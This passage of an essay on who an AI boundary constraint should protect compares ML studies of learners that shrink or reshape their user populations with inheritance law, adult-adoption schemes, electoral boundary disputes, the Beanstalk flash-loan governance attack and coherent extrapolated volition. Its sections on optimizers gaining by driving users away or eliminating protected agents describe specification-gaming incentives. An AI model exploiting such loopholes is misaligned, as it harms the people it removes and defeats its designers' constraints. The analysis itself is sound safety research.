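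| Round | Majority users | Minority users | Dial | Average error, current users | Average error, original 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 896 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.058 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 894 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.035 | 0.094 |

The average error among current users falls by more than half in two rounds, although the service gets slightly worse for the people who started with it. This average is a tracking measure because it covers whoever is present, and it improves here because dissatisfied users leave and are no longer counted. The last column still counts everyone on the original list, as a snapshot would, and shows the decline.

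Hashimoto and colleagues proved that ordinary training can make this gap grow over time, even from a fair starting point. They also tested an autocomplete system on crowdworkers who typed tweets in either African American English or standard American English. Their remedy is to minimize the worst average error over all mixtures of users close to the present one, which protects a minority without anyone having to identify it. In the example, the extreme version of this remedy would set the dial at 0.5. Both groups would then shrink at the same rate, but everyone's error would be 0.25, so more people would leave in total.

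This is drift, since nothing in the training rewards the system for making users leave. The model is fitted to each round's users without accounting for the next round. A capable optimizer that did plan ahead would have an incentive to speed up the departure of its worst-served users, because its average improves when they leave. The study doesn't test whether any real system does this.

### Learners that gain by changing their users

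In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learner begins to benefit from such changes. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a news site's recommendations may drive some readers away and change the tastes of others. Designers often assume that a learner won't exploit such shifts, because they reward it only for its immediate results.

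The paper's simplest test checks that assumption. At every step, the learner can choose an action that gives more reward now but makes the next step worse, or one that gives less reward now but makes the next step better. A learner that maximises only its immediate reward should always choose the first. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces poor performers with copies of good ones. The outer loop compares results over many steps, so it favours learners that happened to improve their own future conditions. Some learners then began to choose the second action, although nobody had rewarded them for planning ahead. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed the test even without the outer loop.

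In a simulated recommendation service, learners under a strong outer loop also raised their scores by changing their users. Unlike in Hashimoto's drift, the change in population was part of what selection rewarded. It also differed from Garcia's scheme because no learner needed to understand or intend anything, so an inspector who looked only for a plan to get rid of users might find none.

Both machine-learning studies used small models and artificial or simplified settings, and neither included a rule against harming anyone. They show that a system can have an incentive to change who is in a population when its membership isn't fixed, but not how strong that incentive would be if the system also had to obey a boundary constraint.

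Krueger and colleagues address this by rotating the learners among several separate environments, so that each one inherits users whom another learner has influenced. A learner then gains nothing by improving its own future audience, and the learners that had failed the test passed it with rotation. But rotation removes only the reward for changing the audience, so users may still leave a service that suits them badly. It also requires several populations that don't affect one another, and these would not exist for an optimizer whose actions reach everyone.

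## How does property law decide when a group of beneficiaries closes?

People often leave money to a group that is still growing, so judges who interpret wills have needed a cutoff date for more than two centuries, just as Texas schools needed a date on which to count their pupils. If a man leaves his savings "to the children of my sister Alma", Alma may have more children after he dies, and a judge may have to decide when it is too late for another child to get a share.

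*Class Gifts under the Restatement (Third) of Property* (Waggoner, 2007) defines a class gift as a gift to beneficiaries who share a group label and whom the giver means to benefit as a group. Waggoner led the drafting of this Restatement, an influential summary of American law on wills and trusts.

Small differences in wording can turn a class into a fixed list. In Waggoner's example, a man with three children, A, B and C, makes a will leaving $100,000. He then has two more, D and E, and A dies childless before him. If the gift is "to my children", the four survivors get $25,000 each. If it is "to my three children, A, B and C", D and E usually get nothing, B and C get a third each, and A's third goes to whoever inherits the rest of the estate. Even "to my three children" normally refers only to the original three. Someone who wrote a boundary constraint for "the world's eight billion people"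 might unintentionally create a snapshot specification in the same way.

### Closing and vesting

A class of beneficiaries closes when nobody else can join it. A member's share vests when her right to it no longer depends on a condition, such as reaching 21. Either can happen first. In the North Carolina Supreme Court's *Joyner v. Duncan* (1980), a man's great-grandchildren each had a vested right from birth, but the class was still open, so each new birth reduced the others' shares.

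The High Court of Australia's *Crane v. Crane* (1949) shows the reverse order. Arthur Crane died in 1932 and left most of his estate to the children of his brother George. Sons would get their shares at 21, and daughters at 21 or when they married. George was a widower with three children, but he remarried in 1937. His eldest son, Gordon, turned 21 in 1939, and William, a son from the second marriage, was born in 1942. The court held that the class had closed on Gordon's birthday, so William got nothing. Gordon's brother Ronald, who was ten then, was in the class but still had to reach 21 to get his share.

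The judges were applying the "rule of convenience", which lawyers also name after the English case *Andrews v. Partington* (1791). Under this rule, if members can claim their shares at a certain age, only those who exist when the first of them reaches that age can benefit. In the Restatement's more general version, a class closes as soon as any member is entitled to a share, unless it has already closed because nobody else can be born or adopted into it.

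The group closed because Gordon's share was one divided by the number of members, and the trustees could not calculate it until they knew the largest number of people who might share. A child already conceived on the closing date counts as a member if later born alive. Under the Restatement, a child whose adoption is under way on that date also counts.

All this is only a default. Many deeds and wills specifically exclude the rule, as the British tax authority notes in HMRC's *Absolute entitlement*.

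### Dividing 120,000

Suppose Alma's brother dies in 2030 and leaves 120,000 for her children. Finn is then 15 and Grace is 10. Hugh is born in 2033.

| Wording of the gift | Class closes | Finn | Grace | Hugh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To Alma's children" | 2030, when the brother dies | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| "Income to my wife for life, then the capital to Alma's children", and the wife dies in 2035 | 2035, when the wife dies | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
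| "To Alma's children at 21" | 2036, when Finn turns 21 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

In the last row, Finn gets his money in 2036, Grace in 2041 and Hugh in 2054. If Hugh had been born in 2037, he would have been too late to share, and Finn and Grace would each have received 60,000.

A closed class can still shrink. If Hugh dies at twelve, his 40,000 normally goes to the other two, who then have 60,000 each. But a will can provide otherwise. When Gordon Crane's sister died at nineteen, a clause about lapsed shares sent her third to the dead man's two brothers.

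The exception is a class that has no members when it would normally close. If Alma has no children in 2030, courts usually keep an immediate gift open for as long as she can have them. If she later has four, each gets 30,000. But if she has one child in 2030 and three more afterwards, the first takes the whole 120,000. Courts make the exception because closing an empty class would leave no one to receive the gift, and the brother presumably meant it to benefit someone.

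Waggoner reports similar reasoning about relatives by marriage. A gift to "my nieces" normally excludes a wife's nieces, but if the giver had no nieces of his own and could not expect any, a court may conclude that he meant hers. A snapshot that covers "all conscious software" would never protect anything if it were issued when none existed. By the reasoning courts use for wills, an empty list is evidence that its author meant to include newcomers.

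### Why not close the class earlier, or never?

The class closes when the brother dies, not when he signs his will, so it includes any child born in between. *Estate of Langdon* gives one reason for closing an immediate gift at death, which is that a will has no effect until its maker dies. Another reason is that someone who writes "children" instead of listing names probably expects more to be born.

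Leaving the class open would delay the older children's shares. George Crane could have had another child at any time, so Gordon would have had to wait until his father died to get money that the will promised him at 21. Justice Dixon explained in *Crane* that such a will contains two inconsistent instructions: every child who reaches 21 is to have a share, and each is to have it at 21. Courts follow the second instruction, even though this excludes some of the children. William lost a share in a large gift because he was born three years after the class closed.

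A definite date also makes cheating harder. The Restatement closes the group for an immediate gift when the giver dies, although the executor may need months to pay it. Waggoner says that waiting until payment would allow manipulation. For example, a couple who wanted another share for their family could delay the paperwork until they had conceived a child.

The rule against perpetuities puts an outer limit on many of these gifts. In its traditional form, it makes an interest void unless it is certain from the start to vest, if it vests at all, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift took effect. Judges considered everything that might happen, however unlikely. USC's *Jee v. Audley* (2020) reprints an English case of 1787 in which a man left money to the daughters of John and Elizabeth Jee if another family line died out. Although the Jees were about seventy, opponents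 of the gift argued that it might include daughters not yet born, whose rights could vest too late, and the court held the whole gift void. The gift would have been valid if the man had named only the daughters then alive.

An age condition can have the same effect. James Deane's will left a gift to those of a man's children who reached 25, and the High Court of Australia affirmed that the gift was void because it might not vest within the period. The will in *Joyner* also used the age of 25, but that gift was valid because the right vested at birth and only payment had to wait.

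Legislatures have since relaxed or abolished the rule. According to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 Explanatory Notes* (2009), a British act of 1964 let courts wait to see whether a gift actually vested too late, and save it by excluding a member whose inclusion would make it invalid. The 2009 act set a period of 125 years for most new trusts in England and Wales. South Dakota has abolished the rule, and Florida allows new trusts to last 1,000 years. As Waggoner observes, questions about who counts as someone's child may therefore arise centuries after the giver's death. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement, still defends limits on control by the dead. It proposes a simpler rule that roughly limits a trust to the lifetimes of beneficiaries no more than two generations younger than its maker.

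### Adopting an adult to add a member

In a class gift, other people decide who joins the class, since Alma controls how many children she has. Adopting an adult to get a share of a trust takes only some paperwork, which is much less work than raising a child.

Amelia Minary's will created a trust for her husband and three sons. When the last of them died, the money would go to her "then surviving heirs" under Kentucky law. Her son Alfred had no children, so he adopted his wife, Myra. The other possible heirs were the two children of his brother Thomas. If each brother's branch took an equal share, the adoption would have given Myra half of the fund and each of Thomas's children a quarter.

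Kentucky allowed the adoption of adults "with the same legal effect" as that of children. Ten years before *Minary v. Citizens Fidelity & Trust Company* (1967), the state's highest court let an adopted wife inherit in an almost identical case. *Ability of Legatee-Husband to Adopt Wife* reports that a man of 58 had adopted his wife of 45, which cut out the institutions that would have taken the money if he had no heirs. In *Minary*, the Court of Appeals of Kentucky called the practice "an act of subterfuge" and concluded that its earlier decision had defeated the wishes of the woman who made the will. The court agreed that adopted children could be Amelia's heirs, but refused to include her son's wife, because he had adopted her only to bring her under an existing will.

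The court also quoted its reasoning from a case about a woman who had the right to use some land for life. If she could adopt anyone she liked as her heir, she could choose who got the land after her, and her limited right would come close to full ownership.

In Florida, the main issue was that a beneficiary had been added secretly. John Goodman's two children were equal beneficiaries of a trust that Courthouse News put at $300 million. In October 2011, while the parents of a man killed in a car crash were suing him, Goodman adopted his 42-year-old girlfriend. Because she was over 35, she could claim a third of the trust at once, according to the ABA Journal. The adoption reduced each child's nominal share from $150 million to $100 million. *Family Law Case Law Updates April 23, 2013* (2014) reports that Goodman told his ex-wife about the adoption only after the time for an appeal had run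 out.

An appeal court set the adoption aside in 2013 because Goodman had committed a fraud on the court by not notifying the children's representatives. One judge went further and wrote that no court could ever uphold the adoption of a lover. As Probate Stars points out, the main ruling depended on the missing notice, so it did not settle whether the adoption would have stood if Goodman had told everyone in time.

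Notice helps only people who have a right to it. In *Edwards v. Maxwell* (2017), decided by the Florida District Court of Appeal, a man had adopted a son in 2004, which added a beneficiary to three family trusts. His biological son later argued that he was entitled to notice of the adoption. The court disagreed because the trustees had complete discretion over payments, so the biological son had no "direct, financial, and immediate interest" in the adoption. The adopted son, who had already received thousands of dollars, remained a beneficiary.

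Other replies deal with membership directly:

- The Restatement includes an adopted person in someone else's class gift only if the adoption took place before adulthood, or the adopter had acted as a parent before then or was a stepparent or foster parent. The test depends on years of conduct, which are much harder to fake than a court form.
- In New Jersey, a man adopted an adult and claimed a place for him in two trusts that mentioned "adopted children". The court held that "children" meant minors, according to LexBlog's *The Stranger to the Adoption Doctrine* (2024).
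- For certain trusts made before March 1964, a New York statute prevents an adopted child from displacing the people who would otherwise inherit, as the New York Courts explain.
- A family can change its own wills. After a woman of 47 adopted a man of 22, her father excluded him by name and then limited "descendants" by adoption to those adopted before 18, according to the Illinois Courts. He could not change his late wife's will, which was already in force.

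These rules can also exclude people who were adopted as adults for sincere reasons. Before same-sex marriage was legal, adoption was the only formal family tie open to some couples. A drafter who used a similar test for copied programs would face the same problem. A long separate history is good evidence that a copy wasn't made just to exploit the rule, but a new copy may be a genuine agent without that history.

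### Children conceived after a parent's death

Courts have long counted a child in the womb as a member of the class. They never had to wait long for the birth, because a child could not be conceived after a parent's death. Frozen sperm, eggs and embryos removed that limit. Waggoner describes a soldier who stores sperm before going to war and is killed. His late mother's trust pays him an income for life, then leaves the capital to his children. If the class closes on the day he dies, a child his widow conceives with the sperm a year later gets nothing.

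The Restatement includes that child if the birth comes within a reasonable time. This gives the widow time to grieve before she decides, but delays the final settlement of the trust. The Uniform Probate Code, a model law for American states, sets fixed deadlines. Under *Section 2-705. Class Gifts Construed to Accord With* (2015), the child counts if it was in the womb within 36 months of the parent's death or born within 45 months, and lived for 120 hours after birth. The nine months between the two deadlines allow for a pregnancy. If the money becomes payable only at a later date, a child in the womb by that date counts under the ordinary rule.

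Suppose the soldier's trust holds 120,000 and he already has one child. If the trustees pay that child everything at once, they may have to recover 60,000 nearly four years later if a second child is born. If they hold back half, the living child has to wait for that money even though a second child may never be born.

Another difficulty is how to prove what the dead parent wanted. According to Waggoner, the Restatement accepts any relevant evidence that he intended to act as a parent to the child, while the Uniform Parentage Act of 2000 required his recorded consent. California requires sperm banks to offer depositors a form for stating their wishes. The 2017 version of the act uses the same 36- and 45-month deadlines as the Uniform Probate Code. *The Uniform Probate Code's New Intestacy and Class Gift Provisions*, by Fellows and Gallanis, describes the Uniform Law Commission's substantial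 2019 amendments to the code's class gift provisions. The act and the code are models, so the law in a particular state may differ.

A program saved to disk before a snapshot's date of issue raises a similar question if it first runs a year later. The drafter could include stored programs that start within a fixed period. A widow can have only a few children in 45 months, but an engineer could start a million programs on the last day of the period. Requiring a public record of each stored program before the date of issue would prevent this, much as the California form records a depositor's wishes before he dies.

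### A fund runs out, but a prohibition does not

Courts close a class mainly because they have to divide a fund. A prohibition on breaches doesn't have to be divided, so anyone can leave Ann alone without knowing how many agents will follow Dee. The case for closing the group does apply to votes and computing time, which have to be divided.

Even when the gift is money, courts may keep a class open if newcomers don't reduce the existing members' shares. Davenport's *Future Interests* (1952) discusses a Pennsylvania will that gave separate $100,000 trusts to members of a class and kept the rest of the estate in another trust for a long period. When another grandson was born in 1949, the lower court refused him a trust because it thought the class had closed at the giver's death. The appeal court reversed that decision in 1951 and kept the class open until the trustees had to distribute the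 remaining capital. The grandson's trust still left less capital for whoever would receive the rest of the estate.

Once the trustees have paid the last share of a fund, it no longer matters who else might have joined the group. A boundary constraint never reaches such a point, because Ann will need protection tomorrow even if nothing breached her boundary today, and Dee will need it once she exists.

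Income from a trust is a closer parallel. Dixon cited another Australian judge's explanation that trustees can divide each payment among those who are members, or may qualify as members, when it arrives. If the 120,000 earns 6,000 a year, Finn and Grace are each allotted 3,000 before Hugh is born, and each of the three is allotted 2,000 afterwards. The class does not have to close for future payments, and a tracking specification works the same way.

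The perpetuity reforms are less useful as a model. "Wait and see" works for money because a court can correct the shares later, but Dee could die if we wait to see whether a plan breaches her boundary. A time limit on a constraint would also end protection for everyone it covered, whereas someone still receives the property when a trust ends.

In the adoption cases, people wanted to enlarge a class, but an optimizer usually gains by shrinking one. Property law also addresses the motive to shrink a class, since a beneficiary's share can grow when another dies. England and most American states generally stop a killer from inheriting from the victim. A drafter could similarly keep a plot off limits after the optimizer ended the agent living there. In the three-plot problem, the optimizer would then gain nothing by killing Ann and Ben, even if ending an agent were not itself a breach. Its total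 under tracking would fall from 25 to 9. The drafter would still have to say whether withholding medicine counts as killing.

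## Who counts when those in power can change the electorate?

Citizens who dispute who may vote rarely have a neutral party to ask. The politicians who write the voting rules usually owe their posts to the existing voters, and a different electorate might remove them. In an inheritance dispute over who belongs to a class of beneficiaries, by contrast, the relatives can ask a judge who has no share in the estate.

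### A vote on who may vote

Suppose a town plans a referendum on whether 16-year-olds may vote in its elections. It first has to decide whether 16-year-olds may vote in the referendum. It could hold an earlier vote on that, but then it would have to decide who may take part in the earlier vote, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the democratic boundary problem. (The boundary here is the edge of an electorate, not of a body or a mind.)

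Frederick Whelan, whose 1983 essay made the problem well known, concluded that democracy cannot solve it. A group can vote only after something else, usually history, has settled who belongs to it. On this view, nobody chose the first electorate democratically. Its members may later vote to admit others, as men did when they gave women the vote, but the people outside have no vote in that decision.

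Robert Dahl complained in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that the great philosophers of democracy almost all ignored the question of who belongs to the electorate. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he answered that it must include every adult subject to the group's laws, apart from people passing through and those with severe mental incapacity. He was replying to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who let every people define itself. Dahl objected that a ruling party could then declare itself the people and call its rule democratic. His criterion works like a tracking specification, since it covers someone who settles in a country or grows up there without requiring a vote to include her. But it assumes a country with borders, and Dahl conceded that where the borders belong cannot be determined from democratic theory alone.

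Other theorists start from who is affected by a decision instead of who must obey it. If a village votes on whether to dam a river, farmers downstream have a lot at stake although the village's laws don't bind them. Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this all-affected principle is circular if it covers only those whom the decision *actually* affects. The dam will affect the farmers only if the village builds it, which may depend on whether the farmers can vote. He therefore extended the principle to everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. As a second best, he suggested that outsiders could claim compensation for harm. Read literally, his principle also covers people who do not exist yet and so cannot vote.

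David Miller argued in *Democracy's Domain* (2009) that the right electorate is one in which democracy can work. Its members have to trust one another and share enough of an identity to accept losing a vote. This favours existing members. It also favours a group that changes slowly, since people more readily give way today if they expect the same neighbours to give way tomorrow.

Gustaf Arrhenius argues in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2005) that the regress isn't fatal, because it arises only if democracy is a method for making decisions. If democracy is instead a standard for judging how a society distributes influence, we can ask, without first voting on it, whether the downstream farmers should have had a say. Under this standard, who should have a say changes as people's stakes change. But the village clerk still has to draw up a roll, and the standard doesn't settle whose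 names belong on it.

A boundary constraint avoids part of this problem because only Ann's consent can open her boundary. But whoever writes the constraint has to decide which things are agents, and cannot let the agents vote on that without first deciding who they are.

### Driving out the opposition

James Michael Curley was mayor of Boston for four terms between 1914 and 1950. His supporters were mostly poor and Irish, and he was openly hostile to the richer Protestants of English descent who tended to vote against him. During the First World War, a British officer is said to have asked whether he could recruit Bostonians of English descent, and Curley told him to take every one of them.

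In *The Curley Effect* (2005), the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argue that this was a sensible way to win elections. Their model has roughly these steps:

1. A mayor belongs to one of two groups, and voters tend to support their own group's candidate.
2. He decides how much to take from the other group and give to his own. Some of the money goes to waste, so the city as a whole gets poorer.
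3. Members of the other group leave if they would do better elsewhere.
4. Those who remain vote on whether to keep him.

If nobody could leave, a harsh policy would cost him votes in the other group. If many can, the same policy removes hostile voters.

Some invented figures show how this can help a mayor win. A city has 100 voters, 45 in the mayor's group and 55 in the other. Under a moderate policy, he gets 90% of his own group and 10% of the other, so he loses with 46 votes. A harsh policy cuts his support in the other group to 5%, which leaves him with 43.25 votes if everyone stays. But he wins if more than 15 of the other group move away. If 20 leave, he gets 42.25 of the remaining 80 votes, a majority of almost 53% with fewer votes than he got under the moderate policy.

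A fixed roll would remove this advantage. If the 20 who moved away kept their votes, the mayor would be back at 43.25 out of 100. But people who no longer live in the city would help govern it, and anyone who moved in later would have no vote. Like the mayor, an optimizer under a tracking specification can gain by making certain people absent.

Glaeser and Shleifer's other examples include Coleman Young, mayor of Detroit from 1974 to 1994, and Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe. They also suggest, citing Britain, that a party can gain by keeping voters in the class that supports it. Their evidence is historical, and they chose cases that fit. Detroit's black population rose from 44% of the city in 1970 to 76% in 1990, but white residents had been leaving since the 1950s, long before Young took office. Curley lost several mayoral elections. Zimbabwe is a poor example of this arithmetic because there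 were so few white Zimbabweans by the 1990s that their departure could hardly change anyone's share of the vote. The model shows that the incentive exists, but we can't tell from these cases how much of the emigration it caused.

### New Caledonia's restricted roll

A government can also change an electorate by bringing people in. New Caledonia is a French territory in the Pacific with about 270,000 inhabitants. The Straits Times' *New Caledonia loyalists emerge largest bloc after election, lack majority* reports that roughly 41% are Kanak, the indigenous people, and 24% are of European origin. The main political divide is over independence, which most Kanak parties support and the parties known as loyalist oppose.

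The two sides and the French state signed the Nouméa Accord in 1998. It set up a gradual transfer of powers and a series of referendums on independence, and it restricted who could vote in the meantime. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (Gosselin, 2026), a report to the French National Assembly, describes the three electoral rolls that resulted. Any French citizen registered in the territory can vote for the French president, parliament and local councils. The independence referendums had a narrower roll. Voters on the third roll, the disputed provincial one, elect three provincial assemblies and, through them, the territory's Congress.

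The original wording of the provincial rule was ambiguous. People who were in the territory by November 1998 could vote after ten years of residence, as could their children once they turned 18. In 1999 France's Constitutional Council read the rule as also admitting people who arrived later, after ten years. A constitutional amendment ended that reading in February 2007. Nobody who arrived after November 1998 could complete ten years before November 2008, so the amendment came before any later arrival had qualified under the ten-year rule, and it took the vote from no one who already had it.

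The table shows how the rules treat six French citizens who stay in the territory.

| Person | Ten-year rule, as read in 1999 | After the 2007 freeze | After the law of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled in 1985 | yes | yes | yes |
| Arrived in 1994 | from 2004 | from 2004 | from 2004 |
| Arrived in 2000 | from 2010 | no | no |
| Born there in 2003, parents settled in 1985 | from 2021 | from 2021 | from 2021 |
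| Born there in 2003, parents arrived in 2000 | from 2021 | no | from 2026 |
| Arrived in 2005, married a qualified voter | from 2015 | no | no |

The ten-year rule is a tracking rule with a delay. The freeze fixed the list of founders but let their children join it, so "frozen" is misleading. According to Gosselin's figures, the provincial roll grew by about 2% a year, from 108,441 voters in 1999 to 181,188 in 2026, as young people came of age. Without the clause for children, the 104,078 people on the 1998 roll would have made up less than 48% of the general roll in 2026, even if all of them had still been alive and registered.

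The clause slowed attrition but did not stop it. The excluded share of registered voters rose from 7.46% in 1999 to 19.28% in 2023, according to the French Sénat's *Intégration des natifs au corps électoral provincial de Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). Not all of this increase represents new arrivals. Officials automatically registered many people before the first referendum, in 2018, and the number excluded jumped from 28,419 to 41,660 that year. That jump accounts for almost two-fifths of the increase between 1999 and 2023. By 2026 the share had fallen to 17.1%, partly because people left after the 2024 riots.

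### Two arguments about fairness

Supporters of independence see the restriction as necessary for self-determination, because a colonized people can't decide its own future if the colonizing state can keep adding voters. This fear has a basis in history, since in 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, recommended mass immigration from France as a safeguard against Kanak nationalism. In RNZ's *French Constitutional Council upholds 'frozen' electoral list in New Caledonia* (2025), Kanak opponents say that opening the roll would "dilute" the indigenous voice. Supporters of independence also see the roll as part of a bargain, which one side shouldn't rewrite before both have agreed on a replacement. Emmanuel Tjibaou, who represents New Caledonia in the National Assembly, says that nobody may change the electorate without the agreement of the colonized people.

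Loyalists reply that people who have lived, worked and paid taxes in a place for 25 years have a right to choose its government. The 2007 freeze also excludes more people every year, and so departs further from universal suffrage, although nobody has voted to make it stricter. France described the restriction as transitional, and the freeze was meant to last until the process of self-determination ended. Voters chose to remain French in all three referendums, in 2018, 2020 and 2021. Independence parties answer that the process did not end properly, since they boycotted the 2021 referendum after France refused to postpone it during a Covid outbreak and a period of Kanak mourning.

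Each argument rests on a principle most democrats accept. The independence side objects to an interested party enlarging the electorate, and the loyalists object to a past bargain permanently excluding people who must obey the laws. Dahl's criterion favours the loyalists, but it presupposes that the country already exists as a unit, which people in New Caledonia dispute. A drafter who finds the loyalist case stronger still has to address the worry that a state will bring in voters to change the result. One answer was the ten-year delay, which makes importing voters slow and expensive, though a state can plan further ahead than ten years.

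In September 2025 the Constitutional Council upheld the freeze against a challenge by an association of excluded voters. It reasoned that parliament had knowingly departed from equal suffrage when it put the restriction into the constitution. But according to RNZ, the Council also said that population changes could justify reviewing the measure later.

### The riots, the failed agreement and the 2026 election

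In May 2024 France's National Assembly approved a constitutional bill that would have let people in New Caledonia vote after ten years' residence. Protests turned into riots that killed 14 people and did more than €2 billion in damage, and the territory's GDP fell by about 13.5%, according to Decloitre (2026), in *French Constitutional Council approves changes to New Caledonia’s electoral roll*. The government dropped the bill, and Parliament postponed the provincial elections due that month three times.

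Negotiators signed a broader text at Bougival, near Paris, in July 2025. It proposed a State of New Caledonia within France, with its own nationality and a new provincial electorate. The main independence coalition, the FLNKS, rejected it, saying its delegates had no mandate to sign. The FLNKS also boycotted the talks that produced a supplement in January 2026. The French Senate passed the constitutional bill in February, but on 2 April the National Assembly voted 190 to 107 for Tjibaou's motion to reject it without debate, as Devpolicy's *After Bougival* (2026) reports.

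The elections had to be held by 28 June, so the government turned to a narrower law that needed no constitutional amendment. It automatically added people born in New Caledonia who were on the general roll but not the provincial one. The Sénat put their number at 10,575, of whom 4,145 had Kanak customary status, so the change did not benefit only the descendants of settlers. Some of them may have been eligible already, because Devpolicy describes them as people who "couldn't or wouldn't" register.

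Congress gave a favourable advisory opinion by 25 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. The FLNKS group voted against because there was no overall agreement and very little time to examine the text. Loyalists abstained because the law left out voters' spouses, whom the minister estimated at between 1,500 and 1,800 people. The Senate approved the law by 304 votes to 20, and the Constitutional Council cleared it on 28 May, reasoning that birth in the territory is a sign of lasting ties to the territory.

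The boundary problem arises at each of these steps. Voters on the frozen roll elected the Congress that gave the opinion. The parliament that made the decision mainly represents people who live on the other side of the world. Tjibaou's alternative, the consent of the colonized people, would require someone to determine who belongs to that people.

About 192,500 people could vote in June, according to Boursorama's *Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), so the voters added by the law made up roughly 5.5% of the roll. About 27,000 registered voters, or 12%, still could not vote. Turnout was 63.71%, slightly lower than in 2019. The main loyalist alliance won 24 of the 54 seats in Congress and the independence parties won 26, according to Decloitre's *Official results confirmed for New Caledonia's provincial elections* (2026). The remaining four went to Éveil océanien, a centrist party with roots among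 migrants from Wallis and Futuna.

The loyalist alliance gained five seats, but DNC's *Provinciales 2026* (2026) reports that the anti-independence camp as a whole lost one, because a more moderate party disappeared from Congress. The balance between the blocs barely moved, and because the ballot is secret, nobody can tell how the new voters affected it. An older rule may have mattered more. In the Southern Province, a list needs votes from 5% of registered voters to win any seat. Maclellan (2026), in *Loyalist surge in New Caledonia, but Congress remains balanced*, counts more than 25,000 votes for lists that fell short, over twice the number of people the law added.

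Tahiti Infos' *Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026) reports that by September Éveil océanien's leader, Milakulo Tukumuli, headed the territory's government and a loyalist presided over Congress. The electoral roll is still unsettled. In late November the French overseas minister told Tjibaou that New Caledonia's parties did not want to resume talks before the presidential term ended. Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026) quotes her as adding that this would not mean a "statu quo", because the government was proposing changes to the law that contains the voting rules.

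### A majority that lasted seconds

Changing New Caledonia's electorate took decades, but on 17 April 2022 an attacker took control of another electorate and gave it up in a single computer transaction.

The target was Beanstalk, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that issued a digital currency meant to stay close to one dollar. People who deposited assets in Beanstalk received votes in proportion to their deposits. Under an emergency procedure, a proposal with two-thirds of the votes could take effect one day after being posted. The attacker posted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets to themselves and waited a day.

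The attacker then used flash loans, which the borrower takes out and repays within one transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the whole transaction is reversed, so the lender needs no collateral. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion, deposited it to gain more than two-thirds of the votes, approved the proposal, emptied the accounts and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept a little under $80 million.

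Beanstalk's voting rule gave votes to whoever held deposits at the moment of the count. The standard fix is to count what each person held at an earlier block, which is a batch of transactions recorded together on the blockchain. A flash loan starts and ends within one block, so it adds nothing to what the borrower held at any earlier one. Compound, a lending program on the same blockchain, had used this method since 2020.

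This snapshot applies to only one vote. Someone who buys tokens today can't influence a proposal already under way but can vote on the next one. The drawbacks are small compared with those of New Caledonia's roll, since nobody is excluded for more than a few days or weeks. But a person who sells all her tokens after the snapshot can still vote on rules that no longer affect her.

It also stops only the cheapest attack. At 5% a year, an ordinary loan of $1 billion costs about $137,000 a day, which is very little compared with $182 million. The borrower's main difficulty is finding security for the loan, and someone rich enough could buy the tokens instead. If the count uses holdings at the block where a proposal appears, an attacker who writes the proposal also chooses when holdings are counted. Averaging each person's holdings over the previous month would make the attack more expensive.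 Like the ten-year residence rule, it requires something that voters cannot get instantly with money.

### Whose wishes would a superintelligence carry out?

In each of these cases someone could redraw the electorate later. Under coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a very powerful AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes agreed. The programmers have to decide whose wishes to include, and that choice might be hard to undo.

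*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) starts with the billions of humans "as they exist today" and lets the majority choose whether to extend citizenship in a later round, for example to chimpanzees. The programmers stop the regress by naming a first electorate, and its members decide whom to admit. This resembles Whelan's account of real electorates.

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation on the website Arbital, gives several reasons for leaving other mammals out of the group whose wishes are extrapolated. People might be wrong about how much animals matter morally, and including animals from the start would make that error permanent. Humans might also regret having counted the animals' extrapolated wishes. And if most people would care about animals after enough reflection, the process will protect animals anyway.

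As Arbital recognizes, the first two reasons would also let the AI's builders extrapolate only themselves and leave out the rest of humanity. So the case depends mostly on a political reason. Living humans can support a project, tolerate it or fight it, and "everyone alive" is a simple line that rival groups might all settle on without being told to. Animals, distant aliens and the dead won't withdraw their support. The living can still choose to count a dead scientist's wishes.

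Yet the base includes infants, people in uncontacted tribes and frozen people whom doctors might one day revive, none of whom could protest either. Arbital answers that ignoring powerless living people seems much worse than ignoring powerless dead ones, and that they will be present in the future that the AI shapes. But a child born the year after the AI starts will be present in that future too, so this reason for including a baby applies equally to her, even though the reason for excluding the dead would exclude her. She differs from the baby in that she has no mind to extrapolate yet, and who she turns out to be may depend on what the AI does. Yudkowsky wants to keep present decisions open to "the rethinking of future generations", but those generations can rethink them only if the first electorate lets them.

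The first electorate might also turn against its own members. Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that a selfish 80% would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, or would allow people to create new minds and torture them. He declined to add a bill of rights because programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be ruling the world themselves. He was willing to let the programmers switch the system off, or try perhaps three definitions of what humanity wants, but thought that searching through many definitions for a result they liked would be gerrymandering.

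Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors and use them to approve or reject the result calculated for everyone. After a rejection, it would repeat the calculation without people who would ignore everybody else's welfare if given unchecked power. If the second result also failed the contributors' check, the AI would shut down. The justification is that people who think it acceptable to override others have little reason to complain when others override them. The safeguard still gives a small group a veto, and it shrinks the electorate after examining how the electorate would decide.

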